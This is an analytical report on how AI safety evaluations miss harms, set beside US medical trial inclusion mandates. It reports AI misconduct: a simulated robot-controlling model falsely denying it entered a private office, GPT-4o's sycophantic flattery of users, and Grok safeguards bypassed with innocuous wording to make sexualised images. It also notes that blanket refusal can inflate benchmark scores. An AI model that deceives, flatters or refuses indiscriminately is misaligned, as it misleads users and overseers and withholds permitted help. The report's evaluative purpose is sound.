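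Downing's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (2026) takes its headline figure from GPT-6 Astra, which refused twice on safety grounds. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 80 percent of its tasks and refused the rest. All 20 refusals came in one scene, where the task was to stab a baby doll. It never refused in the other four scenes, which involved dangers such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. A tester who used only one scene would therefore have reported a refusal rate of either 100 percent or zero, depending on the scene.

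RoboHarm's results are striking, but it isn't a controlled comparison. All 300 trials used robot arms and dangerous tasks, so there are no chat results for the same requests and no harmless tasks to show how often the models would decline or fail anyway. Each task had one wording, and 20 repeats of one scene are weak evidence about other scenes. Several instructions didn't state the danger, so a model had to infer it from what it saw. One of the three models, MolmoAct2, can't refuse in words, so a third of the trials could not have produced a refusal. It completed only six tasks, largely because it was clumsy.

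Robocurve also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, whoever builds the trusted measure of robot capability will become the reference for everyone. But the company published videos and transcripts of the trials, so readers can check the counts.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison, though with a simulated robot. The study gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then while they controlled the robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals. In the simulation, however, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

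The researchers designed these situations to bring out failures and warn that the rates don't reflect real use. They attribute much of the bad behaviour to models not understanding their surroundings. A model controlling a robot has to see what is in the room, which a written hypothetical would describe for it. Such misunderstanding could explain why a knife ended up with the wrong person, but it doesn't explain well why a model would falsely deny something it knew or suspected was true.

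How much this distinction matters depends on the safety claim. An accident caused by poor vision doesn't contradict the claim that a model won't knowingly help someone cause harm, but it counts fully against the claim that a household robot is safe around children, however many safe written answers the model gives.

### When one safety score can stand in for another

If safety scores rose and fell together, a developer could measure one harm and infer the others, without testing every harm in every condition. The best evidence on whether they do comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute that covers eight benchmarks and 192 models.

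Item response theory comes from the testing of people, where it helps to separate how good a student is from how hard the questions were. The researchers sent the models 5,255 test items and marked each reply as a pass or a fail, using each benchmark's own grading method. They dropped items that every model passed or every model failed, since those can't distinguish between models. Then, for each benchmark, they fitted this formula:

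P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability on that benchmark, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Ability includes a willingness to refuse. For an item with a = 2 and b = 1, a model with an ability of 1 passes half the time, one with an ability of 2 passes 88 percent of the time, and one with an ability of 0 passes 12 percent. A computer finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit the whole table of passes and fails.

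This gave each model eight ability scores. For the 134 models with complete results, the researchers calculated how strongly each pair of scores was correlated, then used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of hidden traits that could produce those correlations. One trait explained only 47 percent of the variation between models, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent.

| Trait | Benchmarks | Example of a correlation |
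|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and (in reverse) OR-Bench-Hard | 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

OR-Bench-Hard appears in reverse because it rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on it. AHB, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at −0.56 with TruthfulQA, so a good score on one safety benchmark can predict a bad score on another. An average across all eight benchmarks therefore has no clear meaning, and a developer could raise some of the scores in it by making a model refuse almost everything.

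The names of the traits may not describe them accurately. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks of the eight graded by string matching, in which a program searches replies for set phrases, so their shared trait may partly reflect that method rather than a kind of harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only the existence of at least two traits as firmly established. The truthfulness trait may also partly reflect general ability, which Ren and colleagues found to be closely related to TruthfulQA scores.

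Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that the other can predict. HarmBench scores predict about 79 percent of the variation between models on SORRY-Bench. Estimating a model's SORRY-Bench score from its HarmBench score cuts the typical error by a little over half, compared with assuming that every model is average. The correlation between AdvBench and Health-ORSC is 0.58, so one score predicts 34 percent of the variation in the other and cuts the typical error by less than a fifth.

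HarmBench could therefore stand in for SORRY-Bench to show roughly where a new chatbot ranks among similar ones. To estimate the chatbot's actual failure rate, a tester would also need other models' scores on both benchmarks to convert one score into the other. The substitution would stop working if a developer trained a model specifically to pass HarmBench. It also can't be assumed to work in another language or setting. The researchers say each would need its own calibration, and the AgentHarm results are a good reason to take that seriously.

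When two benchmarks overlap this much, running both in full wastes money. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten items chosen to suit each model ranked the models in almost the same order as the full tests, at 1 to 3 percent of the cost. A developer could spend the savings on cells that have no tests. The first tests in a new language would still be expensive, because testers need results from many models before they can choose the ten items.

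Results can also go out of date without any announcement, so an old score may be a poor substitute for a new one, even on the same test. When the researchers repeated TruthfulQA on one commercially hosted model after two months, 33.6 percent of its results had changed, compared with about 2 percent expected by chance.

The study's largest limitation for questions of coverage is that all its data come from harms that already have benchmarks. Its results don't show whether models that refuse dangerous requests are also less likely to make their users dependent on them. To find out, someone would have to build a test for dependence and run it on enough models to calculate a correlation. This would measure dependence directly in all of those models, so the correlation could replace the test only for later models.

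## What harms found after release reveal about missing tests

Developers sometimes learn from users about a harm they hadn't tested for. Documents from the developer or a regulator may later show which tests existed beforehand and who had already raised the problem. Three cases are unusually well documented, but they became public because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often a gap in testing leads to harm.

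### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check before release. Automated tests measured maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users but also with sensitive topics such as suicide. A small number of real users tried the model and liked it, and the automated results were also good. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published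 rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

Some staff testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the numbers were favourable and OpenAI released it, which it later described as the wrong call. OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, and it also overrode a warning, though a vague one. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and a poor score on a sycophancy test would have been harder to dismiss.

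More user trials of the same kind might not have helped. OpenAI had started rewarding the model in training for replies that earned a thumbs-up, and users sometimes favour agreement. The trial also measured whether users liked the replies.

Researchers already had tests for sycophancy, such as the benchmark in Ren and colleagues' 2024 comparison, so the gap was in OpenAI's release process. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

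A score doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4.1 even though it had measured sycophancy rates of 0.19 and 0.23 for two modes of the model, up from 0.07.

### Emotional dependence and self-harm

OpenAI staff were studying emotional reliance on chatbots when the company released the flattering update, but their work had not yet produced a release test. On 2 May 2025, OpenAI named over-reliance and mental health among the dangers of a sycophantic model. In August, it launched GPT-5 without a standard test for emotional dependence or for conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI said in the system card that such situations were hard to measure, partly because they seemed rare.

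A small share of ChatGPT's users is still a large number of people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15 percent had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 500 million weekly users, these would be 750,000, 750,000 and 350,000 people, with some overlap. The figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress or how often it replied badly, and OpenAI warned that small changes in method could change them a lot.

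On the same day, the company introduced two new tests and ran them on an older model as well as the current one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these shares of acceptable replies in difficult conversations:

| Test | Model of 15 August | Model of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
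| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

Of its 13 category scores, the August model's two lowest were on the new tests. The model may have been worst in the areas OpenAI hadn't been testing, but the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which would lower the August scores. The October scores may be too high, because OpenAI used its written guides to good and bad replies both to train the model and to track its performance. Failures fell by about 95 percent on the emotional reliance test and 90 percent on the mental health test. OpenAI estimated smaller but still substantial reductions in real use, of about 80 and 65 percent respectively.

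Clinicians found that the October model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o, depending on the topic. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even a careful test of these harms is fairly noisy.

OpenAI had tested for self-harm for years. After GPT-5's launch, it acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and it listed long conversations among the things to improve. By October it had built a test set of difficult long conversations. A coverage matrix with one row for self-harm and no column for conversation length would have shown self-harm as tested all along.

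By November, OpenAI's pre-release safety review included the two new tests, according to its *GPT-5.1 System Card*. The main failure over emotional dependence was a missing test, but OpenAI knew this when it launched GPT-5.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

People can use Grok, xAI's chatbot, in its own app, inside the social network X, or by addressing the @Grok account in a public thread there. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users made a huge number of sexualised images of real people, including children, with it.

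Critics had warned about Grok's image generator when it launched in August 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted the civil rights lawyer Alejandra Caraballo, who called it "reckless", though the main worry then was fake election pictures. A year later, xAI launched a "spicy" setting for sexual content. On 5 August 2025, PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) described widespread concern about the lack of guardrails. The anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN warned of the consequences in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. According to Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, people had been using @Grok to make explicit fakes of real people since that summer.

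xAI had published some safety testing by then. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported, but issued one in August. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company listed child sexual abuse material among the requests it wanted the model to refuse. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, describes filters for such requests and a general refusal test, in which a second model judged Grok's responses to single requests that broke xAI's safety policy.

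So xAI had recognised at least part of this danger and had safeguards against it, but the companies later said that users got past them with innocuous-looking words. If the test requests were openly abusive, a good score on them would be weak evidence of how the system handled disguised ones. Popular public benchmarks might not have helped much either, since none of the three that Zeng and colleagues checked in 2024 covered non-consensual nudity.

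The most detailed official findings are in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. The Commissioner examined the companies' privacy impact assessments, written reviews of how a product could expose personal information. X had assessed the image model that Grok adopted in December 2024. The model that replaced it in July 2025 was better at preserving a person's face, but X did not update the assessment to cover it until March 2026.

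xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, because it considered the account just another way to reach existing features. The Commissioner disagreed, since @Grok posts its pictures in public threads, while pictures from the other versions stay private unless the user shares them. xAI had made the same kind of assumption as a developer who expects chat results to hold for an agent. Its assessment did mention sexual exploitation, but it rated the occasional production of sexualised fakes as a "low" risk.

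X's risk reports in the EU had a similar gap. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess their risks every year, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026) notes that the reports did recognise generative AI as a significant source of risk.

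On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. xAI and X began investigating on 28 December but didn't restrict @Grok's image editing until 8 January, or apply the same measures to the other versions of Grok until 14 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the number but concluded that the companies had released the feature without properly assessing its risks.

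X and xAI dispute the Commissioner's conclusions and say they are taking all reasonable steps. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British regulator's case was still open in October 2026, with no finding of a breach, and Vergnolle described the European Commission's case as unresolved in December. On the evidence so far, this was mainly a failure to take a known danger seriously, though the missing assessment of @Grok probably made that danger easier to underestimate.

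### How long the tests took to arrive

| Harm | First dated warning | Public harm | First routine test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Staff testers' doubts, before 24 April 2025 | From 24 April 2025 | Scores published on 7 August 2025 |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 2 May 2025 at the latest | No clear starting date | Announced on 27 October 2025, in use by November |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | August 2024 for fakes in general, August 2025 for sexual ones | Summer 2025, then on a mass scale from late December | No date established |

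OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores 15 weeks after the faulty update, and its tests for emotional dependence came almost six months after it had named the problem. Both delays are counted from the earliest warnings in the documents, so the real delays were probably longer.

For Grok, the last column may stay empty for some time. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reuses the refusal test from Grok 4. By June, X and xAI had promised the Privacy Commissioner of Canada a yearly outside audit of their safeguards but had not yet shown that the safeguards worked.

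### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect many more cases, usually in less detail. Their editors or software gather reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news, then title, describe and categorise each event. The OECD's *Grok AI’s Weak Safeguards Enable Harmful Content and Deepfakes* (2024) is a typical entry. It has an AI-written summary and explains why the event counts as an incident (actual harm) or a hazard (possible harm). It was published a year before the mass production of sexualised images.

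A harm has to attract a reporter's attention before it can enter a database through news coverage. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad cites a 2025 study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos on how news media cover AI harms, and argues that databases contain too many harms from English-speaking countries and too few that affect marginalised or remote communities. People also need to know where to report a problem and be able to do so in a language the staff understand.

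Incident databases don't record how many people use each system, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Suppose that 20 million people use a chatbot in English and 1 million use it in Swahili, and that it seriously harms 1,000 people in each group. The risk to a Swahili speaker is 20 times as high. But if news reports bring 20 of the English cases and one of the Swahili cases into the database, someone who used it to decide what to test would put most of the effort into English.

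Even the company that runs a product may not have a reliable count. By March 2026, X had removed 126 posts containing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to produce a similar figure for its separate app. The count of 126 posts and the estimate of 3 million images cover different places and periods and use different definitions, but a reader who saw only the first number would badly misjudge the scale.

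Slow harms such as deskilling are also hard to record, because there is no single accident for anyone to report.

### Turning incidents into tests

Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, tried to build a test from incident records, which auditors can also use to decide what to check. Kong first listed risks to children from five guides by psychologists and child-safety groups, then searched two databases for words such as "child" and "teens". The search returned about 250 incidents, 90 of them relevant. Most fitted categories the experts had already named, so the incidents added little to the list. Kong attributes this to the databases' focus on extreme cases.

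The final list had six categories, including mental health, privacy and relationships, but Kong built a test only for education. Thirteen incidents in that category described someone interacting with an AI system. From each incident's title and description, a language model generated five harmful requests that the user might have made. Kong added 65 harmless requests and gave all 130 to three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's filter for unsafe content.

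The filters caught only 48 to 51 percent of the 65 harmful requests. However, 37 of the requests were about cheating or other academic dishonesty, and a filter designed to stop violence or abuse might reasonably let a request for exam answers through. The requests also came from just 13 events and were generated by one model as guesses at what the users had said. Kong acknowledges that teachers and other experts should help decide what counts as unsafe. The method is cheap and quick to repeat when new incidents appear, which would help with the long delays in the three cases above, but it can't produce tests for harms that never reach a database.

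### When patching after release is enough

A developer might reply that coverage before release matters less than it seems, because companies can watch for problems afterwards and fix them. OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o update supports this. The company noticed the problem within days, changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the old model the next day. OpenAI also argues that real use helps reveal subtle changes in tone that tests miss. It is probably right, since no team can imagine every way that hundreds of millions of people will use a chatbot.

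Patching works well when users notice a harm quickly, can report it, and suffer little before it is fixed. The developer must also be willing and able to change every copy of the system. An irritating tone or a wrong answer about a film usually meets these conditions. The flattering update only partly met them, because someone may have acted on its bad advice during those few days.

Fixing a system after release works badly for harm that nobody can undo. If the estimate is right, people used Grok to make about 2,100 sexualised images of children on an average day between 29 December and 8 January. A later repair can't retrieve copies that people have already saved. Many of the victims did not use Grok, so they had no reason to watch what it produced. When a failure could lead to a suicide or a biological attack, even one before the repair may be too many.

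Patching also does little for people whose complaints don't reach the developer. Gaikwad argues that faster patching mostly improves protection against harms the developer already hears about. Evidence that companies fix harms in other languages as quickly as those in English would count against this view.

Fixing one product can also leave the same problem in a related one. After X restricted Grok's public account in January, nine Reuters reporters found that the Grok chatbot would still make sexualised images of people who had not consented, even after the reporters warned that the subjects were vulnerable. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on xAI's platform.

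Developers need a test to know whether a repair has worked. OpenAI could report an improvement in conversations about emotional dependence because it had built a measure and applied it to both the old and new models. X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its repairs had cut Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half. X did not make the original total clear, so the Commissioner could not tell how many sexualised images people were still making.

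## What happened when medicine required trials to include neglected groups

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which users and harms to test. Medical researchers in the United States had similar freedom over whom to enrol in trials until Congress limited it in 1993. An inclusion mandate requires a medical study to enrol stated groups, and the American mandates are old enough for researchers to have measured their results. Those results give some idea of whether a law could close gaps in AI testing.

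### From keeping women out to bringing them in

American drug regulators at first kept many women out of trials to protect them. In the early 1960s, news broke that thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects and fetal deaths when women took it during pregnancy. In 1977, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) barred women who could become pregnant from the earliest stages of drug trials, except in trials for life-threatening conditions. According to the National Academies' *Improving Representation in Clinical Trials and Research* (2022), the ban applied even to women who were single, used contraception or had husbands with vasectomies.

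The policy kept these women away from experimental drugs, but they could still take the drugs after approval. Researchers work out doses in early trials, so doctors had less evidence about the right dose for women. Apart from any concern for women's safety, researchers also preferred men because they thought women's changing hormone levels would make the results harder to interpret.

In 1985, a government task force reported that women were getting worse care because too few of them took part in trials. The next year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, adopted a policy on including women and minority groups. It didn't issue guidance on applying the policy until 1989.

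Congress's auditors examined the policy in 1990 and found that NIH had communicated it poorly and applied it inconsistently. The policy didn't cover NIH's own scientists, and it gave researchers little reason to analyse their results by sex. The American Society for Cell Biology's *Half the Population but Are Women Half the Population in Clinical Trials?* recounts that the auditors also concluded NIH had no way to measure women's participation. Without a reliable count from before 1990, it is hard to say how much the later law raised women's enrolment.

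Congress passed that law, the NIH Revitalization Act, in June 1993. It requires NIH to ensure that women and minority groups take part in the research it funds, and that researchers design clinical trials so that they can check whether a treatment affects these groups differently. Researchers can't use cost as a reason to leave these groups out of a trial. The Act doesn't cover trials that drug companies pay for themselves, which the FDA regulates.

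Six weeks later, the FDA reversed its 1977 policy. The FDA's *Evaluation of Sex Differences in Clinical Investigations* (2025) attributes the change to concern that drug development was producing too little information about women, and to a consensus that women should be able to decide for themselves whether to take part. Companies were now allowed, but not required, to enrol these women in early trials.

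### What the 1994 guideline required

NIH (1994) turned the Act into instructions for researchers. Before a large, late-stage trial, they have to review earlier studies for signs that the treatment works differently by sex, race or ethnicity. What they find determines what the trial must do:

| Earlier evidence | What the trial must do |
|---|---|
| Strongly suggests an important difference | Treat each group as a separate main question, with enough participants to answer it |
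| Strongly suggests no important difference | Nothing, though NIH still encourages researchers to include all groups |
| Doesn't strongly suggest either | Enrol enough of each group for a "valid analysis", without needing high statistical power |

NIH expected most trials to fall in the last row, because early studies are usually small and indirect. Under this rule, researchers who don't know whether a group differs have to include it. An AI developer who skips Swahili because the English results are good does the opposite.

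A valid analysis is unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the correct difference in outcomes between two groups. Researchers have to assign people to treatments by a fair process such as randomisation, judge the outcomes without bias and use sound statistics. The analysis can be valid even if the trial has too few participants to be likely to detect a real difference.

Suppose a drug cuts the heart attack rate from 20 to 10 percent in both sexes, and researchers test it on 900 men and 100 women, giving it to half of each group. For men, they would typically find a benefit of 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points. For women, the margin would be about 14 points, so the result would be compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The analysis would be valid for both sexes, but a woman deciding whether to take the drug would learn little from it.

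NIH had a practical reason to accept such weak results. Estimating the effect in women as precisely as in men would take another 800 participants in this example, and each minority group would need a similar number. Other researchers can combine small, unbiased results from many trials, but only if somebody publishes them.

*From Protectionism to Access* criticizes even this weaker requirement, arguing that the expense of subgroup analysis could harm women's health care and that cheaper kinds of research could answer some of the same questions. Statisticians also disagree about how far to trust subgroup results.

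As first printed, the guideline stated that women of childbearing potential "should not be routinely included" in studies, when it should have said "excluded". NIH (1994) reprinted the whole document 19 days later because of typesetting errors.

### Many women in trials, few results by sex

NIH (2001) judged that researchers had achieved inclusion but needed to report their planned analyses more consistently. Later studies mostly support this for women. The National Academies put the share of female participants in NIH-funded trials at 49 percent. But that overall figure can hide large gaps, since a few big studies of women could offset many that included hardly any women.

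*The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (Geller, Koch and colleagues, 2018) looked instead at individual trials, covering 142 NIH-funded randomised trials published in leading American journals in 2015. In the 107 that enrolled both sexes, the median share of women was 46 percent, though 16 trials had less than 30 percent. The same team's earlier survey, *Inclusion, analysis, and reporting of sex and race/ethnicity in clinical trials* (2011), found a median of 37 percent in federally funded trials from 2009. The increase was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

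Far fewer papers reported whether the treatment worked equally well for both sexes. Of the 107 mixed trials, 28 (26 percent) reported at least one outcome by sex or adjusted their results for it. In 2009, 25 percent had reported an outcome by sex. The 26 percent counts adjusting for sex, which still gives a single result for everybody and which NIH says is generally not enough. Only 19 of all 142 trials reported or analysed outcomes by race or ethnicity.

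It isn't clear how much of the enrolment was due to the law. *Reporting of Participant Race, Sex, and Socioeconomic Status in Randomized Clinical Trials* covers trials in general medical journals, regardless of funder. The median share of women in those trials in 2015 was 44 percent, close to the 46 percent in the NIH-funded trials. NIH's rules may have influenced researchers it didn't fund, or women's enrolment may have been rising for other reasons.

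The difference between enrolment and analysis is easier to explain. NIH reviews the enrolment plan before it funds a trial, and researchers then report enrolment every year. They analyse and publish the results at the end, when NIH has much less influence over them. In 2017, NIH told researchers to report these analyses in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials. The papers Geller and colleagues surveyed came out before that, so they can't show whether the requirement helped.

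### Cancer trials and children's trials

Enrolment itself didn't improve everywhere. Murthy and colleagues, in *Participation in cancer clinical trials* (2004), divided the number of people in government-sponsored trials for four common cancers by the estimated number of Americans who developed those cancers. From 2000 to 2002, 1.8 percent of white patients took part, compared with 1.3 percent of Black and Hispanic patients. After adjustment for age, sex and type of cancer, participants in those years were 24 percent less likely to be Black than participants in 1996 to 1998, even though the law was in force in both periods.

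The gap by age was much larger. About 3 percent of patients aged 30 to 64 joined a trial, compared with 0.5 percent of those aged 75 or over. Some older patients are too ill to take part, but the 1993 Act also didn't require trials to include older people.

Reporting in cancer research also remained poor. *Representation of Minorities and Women in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2017) reviewed 1,012 trials completed between 2003 and 2016 and found that only 310 reported participants' ethnicity. Not all of these trials had NIH funding.

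Children's trials did much better. *Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity* (Lee, Narang and colleagues, 2023) covers 208 NIH-funded trials with 99,652 participants. Black children made up 18.5 percent of participants, compared with 13.7 percent of American children, and Hispanic children made up 30 percent, compared with 25.6 percent. About 90 percent of the published papers reported race or ethnicity. Lee and colleagues had expected minority children to be underrepresented, and they credit NIH's policies for the good reporting.

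This success has limits. Another 155 trials met the study's criteria but had no published or registered results. Three quarters of the 208 trials tested behavioural treatments and 14 percent tested drugs, so these trials may have been easier to recruit for than cancer trials. Lee and colleagues also checked whether papers described who took part, not whether they compared how well the treatment worked in each group.

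The reporting format made a large difference to whether researchers used the standard racial categories that NIH requires. Only 3 of the 160 journal papers that reported race used them, and authors can design their own tables in journals. On ClinicalTrials.gov, which provides a structured form, 61 of 77 entries used them. Results from different trials are much harder to combine without the standard categories.

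### Weak exemptions and missed targets

The 1993 Act lets researchers leave out a group when including it would be inappropriate for the participants' health or the purpose of the study. How much this weakens the law depends on how carefully NIH checks their reasons. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Plans and Enrollment Often Fell Short for Underrepresented Groups* (2024) examined a random sample of 30 late-stage trials. (HHS, the Department of Health and Human Services, is NIH's parent department.)

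NIH had approved and funded all 30 trials, but ten planned to enrol nobody from at least one minority racial group, most often Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. This doesn't necessarily break the rules, because NIH doesn't expect every study to include every group. But researchers must justify their choices, and 17 of the 30 plans gave little or no explanation for their enrolment targets. One researcher told the inspectors that he had "guessed".

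Of the 12 trials that had finished recruiting, ten missed their target for at least one underrepresented group. Some missed it narrowly, but one planned to enrol 144 Black Americans and enrolled 74. In all ten, underrepresented groups made up a smaller share of participants than planned. The sample is too small to represent all NIH trials, and the pandemic disrupted recruitment for some of the trials in it.

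NIH can suspend or end a trial that keeps missing its targets. But stopping a nearly finished trial because it has too few Black participants would waste the contribution of everyone who took part, so the threat is not very credible. The inspectors found that NIH more often gave researchers extra time, usually without extra money, or let them change their plans. NIH staff, some of whom oversaw up to 50 trial sites, said that diverse recruitment competed with their other priorities.

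### Paying companies to test drugs in children

Drug companies had little reason to study children because they didn't expect children's medicines to make much money. In 1963, the doctor Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans". In 1998, NIH began requiring the researchers it funded to include children unless they had a scientific or ethical reason not to. The National Academies describe a 2008 survey of NIH's grant reviewers in which fewer than a third thought the inclusion rules had brought more children into research.

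In 1997, Congress offered drug companies a reward for testing drugs in children rather than requiring them to do it. A company that carries out the children's studies the FDA asks for gets six more months of protection from generic competition. The protection covers sales to adults too, and the company gets it even if the drug doesn't work in children. Congress renewed the law in 2002 as the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act.

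The exclusivity reward can be worth far more than the studies cost. Li, Eisenstein and colleagues estimated the returns for nine drugs in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (2007). The median cost was about $12 million and the median net return was about $134 million. Returns ranged from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of more than $500 million, depending mostly on how well the drug sold. The reward therefore gives companies the strongest reason to study drugs that many adults take, which may not be the drugs that children most need.

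The reward also didn't ensure that doctors saw the results. Benjamin and colleagues found in 2006 that medical journals had published only 113 of the 253 studies that companies had submitted to earn the reward. The FDA had the data from all of them and could change a drug's label, but other researchers often couldn't examine that data.

In 2003, Congress passed the Pediatric Research Equity Act, which requires studies in children for many new drugs. The FDA can waive the requirement or let a company finish the studies after it starts selling the drug to adults. Hwang and colleagues reported in *JAMA Pediatrics* that companies had completed only 75 of the 222 studies required for drugs and new uses approved between 2007 and 2014 by the end of 2017.

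The timing of each incentive probably explains much of the difference. A company gets the extra six months only after it submits its studies, while a company with a postponed obligation is already selling its drug. This doesn't prove that rewards work better in general, because companies can ignore an offer that isn't profitable, and the studies they never ran don't appear in a count of submissions.

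### Pulse oximeters and a sleeping pill

Failures in two common medical products show what can go wrong when testers have too little data about a group, or have the data and don't act on it. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate blood oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, which can make the reading too high.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of the same patients' blood. When the oximeter showed an apparently acceptable oxygen level of 92 to 96 percent, the blood test found a dangerously low level, below 88 percent, in 11.7 percent of cases for Black patients and 3.6 percent for white patients. The two measurements could be up to ten minutes apart, and the study used recorded race as a substitute for skin colour, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But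 a hospital that relied on the oximeter could easily have given some Black patients too little oxygen.

Jubran and Tobin had found larger oximeter errors in Black patients as early as 1990. The FDA's 2013 guidance told manufacturers to include people with dark skin in accuracy tests, but the minimum was two people or 15 percent of participants, whichever was larger. Manufacturers could then pool everyone's readings into one accuracy figure, with a typical limit of 3 percentage points of error. If the average error were 2 points for eight light-skinned people and 4 points for two dark-skinned people, the pooled figure would be about 2.5 points. (The formula squares the errors before averaging them.) The device would pass even though its error exceeded the limit for the two dark-skinned people, whom the rule was meant to protect.

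The sleeping pill zolpidem (Ambien) is a more disputed case. In January 2013, the FDA told manufacturers to halve the recommended dose for women, from 10 to 5 milligrams for the standard tablet. Eight hours after a 10-milligram dose, about 15 percent of women and 3 percent of men still had enough in their blood to raise concerns about driving. The FDA had approved the drug two decades earlier, in 1992, so it became a popular example of the harm from neglecting women in drug research.

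Researchers had known for years that women clear zolpidem more slowly, so a lack of female participants can't fully explain the delay. It is also unclear whether women needed the lower dose. In *Zolpidem and Gender* (2019), Greenblatt, Harmatz and Roth reviewed the research and agreed that women have higher blood levels of the drug, but found no good evidence that this makes them worse drivers the next morning. They argued that the lower dose could leave some women with untreated insomnia. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the drug in 2014 and kept the same recommended dose for both sexes.

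The FDA acted on a difference in blood levels, which only partly predicts the difference in accidents. People who test AI systems can make a similar mistake if they count unsafe replies in Yoruba without checking whether anyone could use them.

### Diversity action plans since 2022

In December 2022, Congress extended inclusion rules to many trials that companies pay for. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act requires companies to submit a diversity action plan for late-stage and other pivotal trials. The plan must set enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity, according to *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance* from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. Companies must also explain how they aim to meet these goals, but a plan is a weaker requirement than a quota.

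Companies must submit diversity action plans only for studies that begin enrolling 180 days or more after the FDA issues its final guidance, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. The FDA had a year to issue guidance and took about 18 months to produce a draft, *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024). The final version was due on 26 June 2025, according to AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials*.

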